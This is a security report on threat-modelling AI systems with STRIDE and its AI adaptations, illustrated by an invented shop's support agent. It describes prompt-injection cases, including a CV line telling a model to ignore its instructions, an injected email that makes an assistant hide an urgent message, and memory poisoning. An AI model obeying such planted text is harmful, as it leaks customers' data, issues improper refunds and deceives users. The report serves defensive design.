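# Threat modelling for AI systems: STRIDE, asset-centric methods and the threat register

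## What is threat modelling, and what does an AI model change about it?

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out, before a system ships, what could go wrong with it and what to do about it. It comes from software security, where Microsoft employees did much of the early work from about 1999. The resulting document, called a threat model, describes the system, the threats to it, the responses the team has chosen and the risk that remains. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. These representations are usually drawings, and a team can start on them before anyone has written code, when changes are still easy to make.

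Teams now apply threat modelling to products built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only some of the method's original assumptions hold for these models.

### The four questions

Most current methods fit a framework of four questions that Adam Shostack, a security engineer, developed between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

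Teams normally answer the question "What are we working on?" with a diagram. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change.

Teams identify threats by asking "What can go wrong?" The question is deliberately loose so that executives and engineers can both answer it without arguing over what counts as a threat. Teams that want more structure use a checklist such as STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege) or start from what they want to protect.

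Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* gives four responses to the question "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a threat (make it harder to carry out), eliminate it by removing the feature that creates it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it.

To answer "Did we do a good job?", the team checks whether the diagram matches what the engineers built, whether each threat got a sensible response, and whether a test exists that would detect the problem. The Manifesto requires only a "good enough" job. Shostack sees the appeal of that for beginners but thinks it distracts from long-term improvement.

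NIST, the US standards institute, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system. This includes accidents as well as attacks. NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger. A mitigation is a measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful. An asset is anything that needs protection, either for its own value or because it guards something of value. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* counts customer trust as an asset, alongside passwords and credit card data.

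### Language models, agents and prompt injection

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it has no information about a particular shop's orders. Developers therefore add retrieval, in which ordinary code searches a set of documents or records and pastes what it finds into the prompt.

In an agent, the language model also chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" that the surrounding code runs when the model's output calls for them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents can do, lists an agent's parts: a model, a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, the tools, and conventional code that passes arguments to the tools and results back to the model. The model selects a tool, the code runs it and adds the result to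 the prompt, and this loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

Everything in that prompt reaches the model as one stream of tokens. The developer's instructions, the customer's question and a retrieved document come from different sources, but nothing in the model enforces a separation between them. Prompt injection exploits this to make the model follow instructions in text it was given as data. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

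### A support agent and its diagram

This report uses an invented online shop as its example throughout. The shop's support agent reads customer emails, retrieves help pages and order records, keeps notes on customers between sessions, sends replies, and issues refunds of up to 100 euros without approval. The agent uses a language model that the shop accesses through another company's interface.

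To answer the first question, the team draws a data flow diagram, which shows a system as processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. A University of Minnesota course handout describes outside parties as things the system interacts with but the team does not get to design. The model provider fits that description, even though the model does the agent's most important work.

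The drawing has one process at its centre, the agent program. This is the shop's own code, which collects an email, assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and runs the tools. It deals with four outside parties: the customer (in effect, anyone who can send an email), the model provider, the payment service that carries out refunds, and the support staff, who must approve any refund above 100 euros. The agent program reads from three data stores (the help pages, the order records and the customer notes) and writes to the notes. Edinburgh Napier University teaches that every data flow must begin or end at a process. Emails and order records therefore reach the model provider only through the agent program, which mixes them into the prompt.

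Next come the trust boundaries, lines in the diagram where data or requests pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. The shop's diagram has three:

- Between customers and the agent program. Emails from strangers come in and replies go out.
- Between the agent program and the model provider. Prompts containing customers' personal data go out, and text that will trigger actions comes back. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* singles out the outward flow: a company that calls someone else's model has to worry about what each call discloses.
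- Between the agent program and the two things that can do most damage, the order records and the payment service. The program handles strangers' text all day, while the order records cover every customer.

The help pages are on the agent program's side of the third line because only staff write them. The notes are on that side too, but with less justification, because the agent writes them from what customers have written.

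According to Microsoft's design-review guidance, a well-written threat names the actor, the preconditions, what the actor does and the consequences for assets and users. For the shop, one such threat is that an outsider with an email account, who knows or guesses another customer's order number, sends an ordinary-looking question with hidden instructions in it. The agent looks up that order and puts its details in the reply, so the outsider learns the other customer's name, address and purchases.

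The email crosses the first boundary in the diagram, and the agent program pastes it into the prompt. The model's output calls the order look-up with the other customer's number. The program runs the call because the current design lets the tool return any order. The record joins the prompt, the model drafts a reply containing it, and the program sends the reply back across the first boundary. The attack requires no stolen password, and every component works as its engineers built it.

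Two vulnerabilities combine here. The model may follow instructions in an email, and the look-up tool does not check whose order it returns. An obvious mitigation is to check in ordinary code that the order belongs to the customer whose email the agent is answering.

### What the model changes

Microsoft's February 2026 post *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues that threat modelling evolved around software with known code paths and stable ways of failing. It names three characteristics of AI systems that undermine these assumptions: nondeterminism, a bias towards following instructions, and expansion through tools and memory.

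**Nondeterminism** means that the same input can produce different outputs. Part of this is deliberate, since the software around a model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should repeat exactly.

An AI model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers traced the variation to server load. A server handles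 requests in batches, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and a different order changes the rounding. When the researchers switched to numerical routines that are unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. These routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 even with an improved version of them.

So this kind of nondeterminism is partly an engineering choice, and Microsoft's post makes it sound more inherent than it is. That doesn't help the shop much, because it does not run the servers. Even exact repeatability would be of limited use, because an attacker can reword an email without limit and each wording is a new input. The team therefore learns very little from one test in which a hidden instruction fails. It has to consider how often the agent fails across many wordings and runs, whereas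 a team building an older threat model could often follow a single path through the code.

**The bias towards following instructions** makes prompt injection work. Developers train models to be helpful and compliant, which makes them easier to steer with planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that tested this. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack the paper illustrates, the assistant did both and gave the user a normal-looking summary.

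Across 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know that much, so these figures do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. The competition was harder for attackers than the shop's case in one respect, because most scenarios also required the attack to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. The outsider who wants another customer's order receives the reply directly and has no user to deceive.

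Agents complicate the diagram because older threat models treat the movement of information (data flow) and the sequence of operations a program executes (control flow) as separate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) argues that the two are unavoidably intertwined in an agent, and merges them into one "task flow". In the shop's diagram, the arrow labelled "customer email" looks like data, but the email can also determine which tool runs next.

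Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Parameterised queries solve it by guaranteeing that the database never executes the user's text. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never have one. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions, or marking external text as data, makes a successful injection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

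**Expansion through tools and memory** determines how far a failure can spread. Without tools, an email containing injected instructions could at worst produce a bad reply. If the model has tools, David C suggests, a team should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. In the shop's case, the attacker could access the order records and obtain repeated 100-euro refunds.

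*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on securing agents that run computing infrastructure, points out that an agent with memory across sessions can carry a single injection into later ones. Companies have already tried to exploit this for marketing. Security researchers at Microsoft reported in February 2026 that firms were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button passes the assistant a prompt meant to store a lasting entry in its memory, for instance that the company is a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, though this count doesn't show how often the attempts succeeded. The shop's customer notes are vulnerable to the same attack. An email in March could plant a false entry that the agent reads in June, when the original email is no longer in the prompt.

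This is in tension with Shostack's advice to analyse only the part that a team is working on. In its February post, Microsoft warns that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, and asks teams to treat prompt assembly as a security boundary. Shostack concedes that narrow scopes can miss threats that appear only when parts combine, but he thinks ever-wider analyses yield fewer findings that anyone can act on. For an agent, the wider scope is better justified, at least as far as its tools and memory reach. For example, the team that writes the shop's order look-up would see nothing wrong with it on the team's own diagram.

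### What stays the same

In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack takes a position between security staff who think AI brings nothing new and those who think it needs entirely new methods. The shop's diagram supports his view. Most of the questions the team must ask about it would be the same if the agent were a web form, such as who can log in to the order database, where the program keeps its credentials for the payment service, and whether its software libraries are up to date. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, which is older but still online, warns that neglecting such traditional threats helps to enable attacks specific to AI.

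The standard design rules also apply to AI systems. Least privilege gives each component only the access it needs, and "assume breach" means planning for a control to fail. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses only classical security ideas to classify the language model as an untrusted generator of code. Other software must validate the model's output before executing anything.

Traditional threat modelling also allows for leftover risk. Accepting a threat has long been one of the standard responses, and Microsoft's own design-review guidance says security isn't "all or nothing" and recommends partial mitigations in layers. Microsoft's February post, however, contrasts AI with a traditional threat modelling that assumes teams can mitigate risks completely, which few practitioners would recognise as a description of their work.

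The ownership check on the order look-up is ordinary access control of this kind. It would stop the tool from returning another customer's order regardless of the model's output, provided the shop can tell who is writing. David C passes on a broader rule with the same logic, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would remove a feature the shop wants, because customers cannot issue refunds to themselves and so an agent reading their emails could not issue refunds either. The ownership check does not protect against improper refunds, since an attacker who wants 100 euros can ask for a refund on their own order.

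## How is STRIDE applied to a machine-learning system?

A team applies STRIDE by asking which of its six kinds of threat could occur at each point in the system's data flow diagram. Machine-learning systems have parts that ordinary software lacks, such as training data, and attackers can exploit them in ways STRIDE's inventors had no reason to consider. Two groups of researchers have published adaptations for these systems, both called STRIDE-AI.

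### Six threats and six properties

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed STRIDE to their colleagues at Microsoft as a way to find threats during design. Their article appeared in an internal journal and, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for over a decade. Their examples come from the Windows software of the time and include forged email, altered network packets and programs that use all of a server's processing time.

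Microsoft later paired each threat with the security property it violates. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues explain in *Threat Modeling* (2006) that developers want their systems to have integrity and availability, but no programming interface supplies these properties on request, so the pairing gives developers specific threats to look for. The definitions in the table come from Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007). Microsoft used the chart to teach developers how to get from a diagram to a list of threats, after previously asking them to brainstorm.

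| Threat | Property violated | Definition | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating something or someone else | A stranger forges a customer's email address |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone changes the delivery address in an order record |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | A customer denies having asked for a refund |
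| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | A reply contains another customer's order |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | A flood of emails delays every reply |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | A customer gets a refund above 100 euros without staff approval |

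### Going through the diagram

At first, Microsoft's teams had the six STRIDE categories but no settled way to use them. The Microsoft post *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* describes big meetings in which people took each piece of a diagram and asked what the spoofing threat was, then the tampering threat, and so on. The post criticizes this approach as too ad hoc.

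The procedure that replaced it, STRIDE per element, narrows the questions. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), traces it to an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. Threats tend to cluster by type of element, so analysts check only the categories that usually occur there:

- **Process:** all six.
- **Data store:** tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. If the store is a log, repudiation too, because an attacker may delete the evidence.
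- **Data flow:** tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.
- **Outside party:** spoofing and repudiation.

The shop's diagram has one process, three data stores and four outside parties. The process raises six questions, each data store three and each outside party two, for a total of 23. Each data flow adds three more. For the order records, the team asks whether someone could alter them, read them or make them unavailable. For the customer, it asks who else could write in the customer's name and whether the customer could later deny having written.

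This list reflects the kinds of problem that Microsoft issued security updates for. Shostack makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it and expects other organisations to extend or replace it.

Each STRIDE category describes a kind of harm, but analysts also need to know how attackers cause it. Hernan and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary company that collects sales figures from its sales staff over the internet. They first identify the obvious tampering threat, that someone could change the figures in transit. They then consult a threat tree, a diagram of the ways to carry out a threat, and see that the team must check whether the data flow has a defence against replay, the resending of a valid message. Without one, a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. Hernan and colleagues say that even experienced security staff could easily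 overlook this attack, although it was already well known.

### Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani wrote *STRIDE-AI* (2021) for security practitioners who have to assess machine-learning systems, and extended the method in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Their version starts from assets, whereas plain STRIDE starts from the elements of a diagram.

The analyst first lists what the team uses and produces, from the initial requirements to the maintenance of the finished model. Mauri and Damiani sort these assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts (such as the model's architecture). Their 2021 paper covers seven data assets, and their 2022 paper covers 18 assets from the data, model and artefact groups. They divide data more finely than most diagrams would, treating raw data, labelled data (examples with the right answers attached),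 validation data and held-out test cases as separate assets because each can fail in its own way.

To find those failures, the 2022 paper uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique with military origins. For each asset, the people responsible write down its functions, what those functions depend on, and the defects that could impair them. Mauri and Damiani supply questions such as "What must the asset not do?" and "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" Applied to validation data, the technique can reveal a way to disrupt training. Developers check a model against this data during training and may stop when the error rises too far, since that suggests the model is fitting the training examples too closely. Changing a single validation item may be enough to cause a false rise and end the training early. The technique also covers accidental failures, such as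 raw data that doesn't represent the cases the model will meet.

Mauri and Damiani then redefine the security properties for machine learning. Under their definition, availability requires a model to compute useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise. A model that promptly returns nonsense for every request therefore fails this requirement, even though the server is up.

In a machine-learning system, confidentiality means that using a model exposes nothing except its input and output. The definition for training data is more exact. Suppose a team trains a model *F* on a dataset that includes a record *e*, then replaces *e* with a random record and trains a second model, *F′*. The dataset is confidential if an observer learns no more about *e* from watching *F* than from watching *F′*. A nearest-neighbour model, which answers each query by looking up the most similar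 training example, fails this test badly because it contains its training data.

Hardly any useful model could meet this standard if it is read literally, because learning from a record normally leaves some trace of it. The 2021 paper cites Cynthia Dwork's work on differential privacy, which allows a small, bounded difference between models trained with and without the record. That standard would be more practical, but Mauri and Damiani give no such bound.

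In the mapping step, the analyst looks up the asset in a table that lists the properties it needs, the STRIDE threats that violate them and some known attacks. Labelled data, for example, needs authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. The analyst then works out with the developers how each threat could occur in their system.

### From failure to control in the TOREADOR case

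Mauri and Damiani apply the method to a system from TOREADOR, an EU research project. Light-source, a renewable energy company, uses the project's platform to predict hardware failures at solar power sites. Sensors send readings to a data logger, a card that signs them and forwards them to Light-source's own platform. There, Light-source labels the readings and streams them to TOREADOR, which trains the model.

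That stream is the asset, and it counts as labelled data. Labelled data fails when someone deletes enough records, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Any of these can shift the boundary between classes, causing the model to miss failures or predict ones that don't happen. The table lists spoofing and tampering as the threats.

The threat tree for tampering has two main branches. An attacker could inject records that did not come from Light-source, or flip the labels on records that did. The loggers' signatures protect against injection, so the analyst can delete that branch. Khalifa University, where Damiani works, calls this "tree pruning" in its course slides on the method. The signatures don't protect the labels, because Light-source attaches them after the loggers have signed the readings.

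This finding is useful because a team could easily assume that signed data is safe. The papers don't name a control for the remaining branch, but Light-source could sign each record again after attaching the label. That would protect the labels on their way to TOREADOR, but an intruder already logged in to Light-source's platform could change them before the second signature.

The choice of controls is the least developed part of the method. The 2021 abstract promises guidance on it, but the conclusion places it "outside the scope of this paper". In 2022 Mauri and Damiani write that no method of identifying threats is effective without such guidance, but they leave the subject to future research, so the method is unfinished by their own standard. They suggest that distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains, could provide a complete set of controls, but they don't test this.

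The mapping is also manual, and it contains inconsistencies. In the general table of the 2021 paper, raw data needs authenticity, confidentiality, availability and authorisation, but in the Light-source case, the raw data stream needs authenticity and integrity. The row for labelled data omits availability, yet one of the known attacks in that row "targets availability" by filling the training set with random samples. For the trained model, the worked example of tampering is an attacker who moves the computation from graphics chips to a slower processor. Most analysts would call this denial of service, since it doubles the delay and the predictions arrive out of date.

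How much this matters depends on how a team uses the categories. Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology", and in plain STRIDE a threat listed under the wrong heading is still on the list. In Mauri and Damiani's method, the analyst reads the threats off a table, so they may never ask about a property that is missing from the row.

The only evidence that the method works is this one case. The method's inventors applied it themselves, to a company in a project that helped fund their research. Neither paper reports anyone else using the method or compares its results with plain STRIDE's. The case shows that two experts can follow the steps and reach a sensible result.

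### The other STRIDE-AI

The second *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) doesn't cite Mauri and Damiani, and the two methods have little in common beyond starting from STRIDE. The 2026 paper is mainly about language models. Instead of an inventory of assets, it uses a matrix that pairs each STRIDE category with one AI threat.

| STRIDE category | Mauri and Damiani: property to protect | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz: threat to look for |
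|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity: the output verifiably came from the model | Model impersonation: a fake service poses as a trusted model and records users' prompts |
| Tampering | Integrity: unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information used or produced during the model's life | Data or model poisoning: an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Provenance loss: without logs, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
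| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: using the model reveals only its input and output | Model inversion: repeated queries reconstruct training data, such as patient records |
| Denial of service | Availability: the model computes useful outputs | Resource exhaustion: crafted inputs maximise energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Alignment bypass: prompts get the model to produce content that its safety training forbids |

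The matrix is quicker to use than Mauri and Damiani's tables, but narrower than the checklist it adapts. When the shop's agent sends an outsider another customer's order, that is information disclosure but not model inversion, because the order was never in the training data. A team that used only the matrix could miss it.

The team first maps the data flows and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on them. It then applies the matrix at each boundary, builds attack trees (much the same as threat trees), and chooses mitigations according to a risk score. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz never define a probabilistic trust boundary. They may mean a boundary where protection depends on a model that behaves as intended only some of the time. Such boundaries would be worth marking, but without a definition, two teams could place them quite differently.

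Unlike Mauri and Damiani, they ran a test, using a sandboxed chatbot they had built on Llama-3-8b, a small language model. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customer emails. They wrote 50 adversarial prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. The success rate was 80%. It fell to 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped each email in markers identifying it as an email.

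These figures measure how well two mitigations worked on one chatbot and provide very little evidence of how well STRIDE-AI finds threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz write that their threat model "correctly predicted" indirect prompt injection as a critical risk, but they cite a 2023 paper on that attack and had designed the chatbot to read untrusted emails. An analyst with plain STRIDE and a basic knowledge of language models might well have predicted it too. The paper doesn't compare the two methods or test STRIDE-AI with other analysts. It does acknowledge that it tested only one sandbox system and that the scores rely heavily on judgement.

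Some of the percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of runs. Each category had 30 runs, and 85% of 30 is 25.5. The overall figure of 15% after mitigation would be 22.5 successes out of 150. The figures may be rounded to the nearest five, but the paper doesn't mention rounding. It also doesn't report any attacks rewritten to get round the new markers, which a real attacker would try.

### Would STRIDE lead an analyst to perturbation attacks?

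In a perturbation attack, someone makes small changes to an input so that a model gives the wrong answer. Microsoft's catalogue of machine-learning failures gives the example of adding noise to an X-ray image, which changes the result from "normal" to "abnormal". Shostack discussed this example in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) and wrote that he would not expect a STRIDE-centred analysis to discover perturbation attacks "without special training for the analysts".

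Shostack thinks the attack falls within STRIDE. Microsoft's catalogue says that the attacker needs no special privileges and does not misuse the system in any traditional way, but Shostack disagrees on both points. In his sketch of an X-ray system, the attacker needs write permission to put the altered image back into the hospital's image store, and altering the image is ordinary tampering. He objects that the word "tampering" wouldn't bring this attack to mind.

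That seems right for the X-ray system. STRIDE per element lists tampering for every data store, so an analyst with no training in machine learning would ask whether someone could alter an image. They would probably think of swapped or deleted scans, and would have no reason to think of faint noise that changes only the model's answer. The omission might do little harm. If the scanner signs each image and the model accepts only images with a valid signature, that control stops both kinds of tampering.

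The omission matters more when the attacker is allowed to supply the input. Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to block photos of banned goods, and a seller alters a photo until the model accepts it. Signatures and access controls don't help, because the seller has changed only their own photo and uploaded it through their own account. Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity doesn't cover the case either, because it concerns changes by unauthorised parties. Someone who already knew the attack could file it under elevation of privilege, since the seller gets around a rule, but nothing in that category would prompt an untrained analyst to check the photo.

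Even people who know about perturbation attacks disagree on where they belong in STRIDE. Shostack counts the X-ray example as tampering. Mauri and Damiani describe an attacker who "stealthily modifies raw data", but their row for raw data, where they list this attack, omits integrity and tampering. They also list model evasion, another name for much the same attack, under deployed models, where all six categories apply. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend a software toolkit for testing against perturbations, but their matrix has no entry for them. Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a practitioner's account, reports that most attacks specific to machine learning map easily to STRIDE and names perturbation as the exception.

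None of these authors tested the checklist on untrained analysts, so Shostack's objection remains a prediction, though he has long experience of teaching the method. The objection also applies outside machine learning, since STRIDE would not have led a novice to the replay attack on the sales figures either. Microsoft intended STRIDE per element for engineers with "a modicum of security expertise", as Shostack put it in 2008, and most of those engineers did not know how image classifiers fail.

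### Better checklists or longer lists of attacks?

Much of what the two adaptations add to STRIDE is information about known attacks. The 2026 matrix consists almost entirely of such attacks, with one example per category. Mauri and Damiani's tables list more attacks, for more assets. A team could get some of the same benefit by using plain STRIDE with a short list of attacks such as Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling*, which covers stealing a model, tricking it, recovering its training data, poisoning that data and attacking the supply chain.

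Hernan and colleagues report that ready-made threat trees effectively kept teams at Microsoft from overlooking known attacks, though they give no figures. They also expected teams to add new attacks to the trees as they learned of them. A printed matrix needs the same upkeep, and Mauri and Damiani accept that analysts must keep updating their lists of failure modes.

Mauri and Damiani's inventory also makes the team account for training and validation data that a diagram of the finished product would leave out. This improves the diagram but doesn't change the checklist. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack makes a similar point about Microsoft's machine-learning guidance, which includes a question about whether a team trains on user-supplied data. He would instead have the team draw a data flow diagram that includes its training data. In the Light-source case, a diagram that showed labelling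 as a separate process after the data logger would have prompted the question about tampered labels under plain STRIDE.

The redefined properties come closest to improving the checklist itself. An analyst who thinks availability means the server responds could miss that poisoned data has made a model useless. An analyst who thinks confidentiality means nobody can open the training files could miss what the model's answers reveal about them. The new definitions cover both problems, and the analyst doesn't need to know a particular attack to apply them. Neither paper tests whether the new definitions help in practice, though it would be fairly easy to do so by giving some analysts the old definitions and others the new ones.

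The gain for the shop is small. It doesn't train a model, so most of the 18 assets belong to the model provider and are outside the team's control. The main ones left are the deployed model and its inferences (outputs). For the deployed model, Mauri and Damiani list all six threats, which plain STRIDE already does for any process. For inferences, they omit confidentiality, even though the known attack they cite is eavesdropping, so that row would not prompt a team to ask whether a reply could contain another customer's order. There are no rows for the prompt, the help pages or the customer notes. The 2026 matrix by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz is closer to the shop's problem because it includes instructions hidden in an email as a form of alignment bypass, but it has no entry for what an agent could then do with a refund tool.

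## Is STRIDE enough for AI agents?

Neither version of STRIDE-AI covers what an agent can do with its tools, so the shop's team goes back to plain STRIDE. The team finds at least one plausible threat to the support agent in each of the six categories.

| Category | Part of the diagram | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Customer | An email contains a paragraph laid out like a note from support staff, "confirming" that the sender is a different customer |
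| Tampering | Customer notes | An email gets the agent to record that a customer is entitled to refunds without returning anything |
| Repudiation | Agent program | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the shop has kept the payment record but not the prompt that led to it |
| Information disclosure | Replies to customers | Hidden instructions get the agent to send an outsider another customer's name, address and purchases |
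| Denial of service | Agent program | One email sets off hundreds of order look-ups and uses up the shop's daily allowance with the model provider |
| Elevation of privilege | Agent program | A customer whose refund the staff have already refused gets the agent to pay it |

The STRIDE categories still help the team find threats, but they no longer separate one threat from another. In every row except repudiation, the attack works because the model acts on text in an email.

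### One email in several categories

An outsider who hides instructions in an email to obtain another customer's order causes information disclosure. The attack is also elevation of privilege, because the outsider gains the use of the agent's access to the order records. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit security organisation, calls this a confused deputy problem, in which a person tricks an agent into using privileges that the person lacks. An analyst could also call the attack tampering, since the outsider has changed the instructions the model works from, or spoofing, if the hidden text is made to look like a message from the developer.

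STRIDE per element can obscure this threat. Tampering is the closest of the categories for a data flow such as the customer's email, but most engineers would take it to mean that someone altered the message in transit. This email arrives exactly as the outsider wrote it. The analyst is more likely to find the threat when examining the agent program, where all six categories apply.

The category can also influence the choice of control. Information disclosure suggests scanning replies for other people's data, tampering suggests stripping hidden text from emails before they reach the prompt, and elevation of privilege suggests the ownership check on the order look-up. The ownership check is the most reliable of the three controls, and a team that thought only about tampering could miss it.

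### The case for a new framework

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents because an agent has no fixed role. It is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor, and it may be a trusted insider to one process and a potential attacker to another. The shop's agent fits this description because it runs code, keeps notes, carries order details into replies and requests payments.

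Under STRIDE per element, labelling an element wrongly could hide threats. The team has drawn the agent as a process, so it wouldn't miss a whole category here, but it could still overlook some versions of a threat. For example, if the team also thought of the agent as an actor, it would ask whether anyone could establish afterwards why the agent had issued a refund. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations go further and assume from the start that their own agents are insider threats.

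Leath and Huang (2026) raise a different objection in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, published on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. They argue that trust boundaries in conventional software are relatively static. An agent, by contrast, may respond to a single message by reading a file, running a command, querying a database and sending the results to an outside address. Each action crosses a different boundary. The model's output determines which boundaries the agent crosses while the system is running, and an attacker may have written the text that influences that output.

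In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) also objects that STRIDE doesn't explicitly cover attacks on machine learning or interactions between agents. His examples include trading agents that collude to manipulate prices. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) add that STRIDE treats every architecture as static and is weak at modelling emergent behaviour.

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that new frameworks are needed because security staff can give only statistical assurances about AI. That is a good reason to change how teams test their controls, but a weaker reason to change how they look for threats.

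### What a better diagram recovers

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) still applies STRIDE to the whole system and thinks data flow diagrams don't need to be extended for language models or the servers that supply their tools. In *Don't Bury the Model T*, an episode of The Security Table podcast, security practitioners also reject the idea that nondeterministic systems need "an entirely new threat-modeling religion".

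Overlap between categories matters less if a team uses them to prompt ideas. Shostack designed PHANTOM-B, his list of threats for language models, for this purpose, and he accepts that some real threats may be hard to place under any heading. The same reasoning applies to STRIDE. If the shop's team finds the hidden email under both tampering and elevation of privilege, it has lost a few minutes. The duplication causes trouble only if the team later counts or ranks the two entries as separate threats.

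The objection about boundaries also has a fairly good answer, because engineers decide in advance which tools the model can choose from at run time. The shop's agent has a short, fixed list of tools, so the team can draw every possible boundary crossing and assume that any email might cause any of them.

To make this visible, the team could split the agent program into two processes, a prompt builder and a tool runner. The prompt builder sends the customer's text to the model provider. The provider's output then goes to the tool runner, which has access to the order records and the payment service. The diagram now shows a continuous path from a stranger's email to a payment. When the analyst reaches elevation of privilege at the tool runner, they would naturally ask whether the model's output could trigger something the customer isn't entitled to. The extra process adds six questions to the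 previous 23, and the new data flows add more.

This works less well as an agent's range of actions grows. Leath and Huang's example agent can run shell commands, and someone who controls a shell can open connections that aren't on the diagram. An agent that discovers new tools while running presents the same problem.

A better diagram also doesn't help much with failures that involve no attacker. In Bishop Fox's example, an agent that books flights might choose the wrong year because later flights are cheaper. The shop's agent might misread a request to return one of three lamps and refund all three. STRIDE wouldn't lead the team to look for that mistake.

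Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B because he accepts that STRIDE may not cover every threat specific to language models. The list has eight entries: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. Over-reliance, which means acting on a model's results without enough oversight, would prompt the team to consider the lamps. Shostack suggests that teams try the list but presents no test of it. He therefore thinks STRIDE needs a supplement for the parts of a system that use a language model.

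### ASTRIDE's seventh category

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a category, A, to STRIDE itself for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, subverted reasoning and context poisoning (planting false material in an agent's memory or prompt).

This gives the hidden email an obvious heading, but the categories still overlap. The original six describe what goes wrong, while A describes the kind of system under attack, so most threats under A also belong in another category. A is useful as a reminder, because an analyst who reaches it will ask whether text could act as an instruction, which they might not think to ask under "tampering".

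The Cloud Security Alliance has published a similar extension with two new categories, "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding". The first is close to repudiation. The second covers poor judgements a model makes because it lacks context or someone has interfered with it, so it would include the mistaken refund for the lamps.

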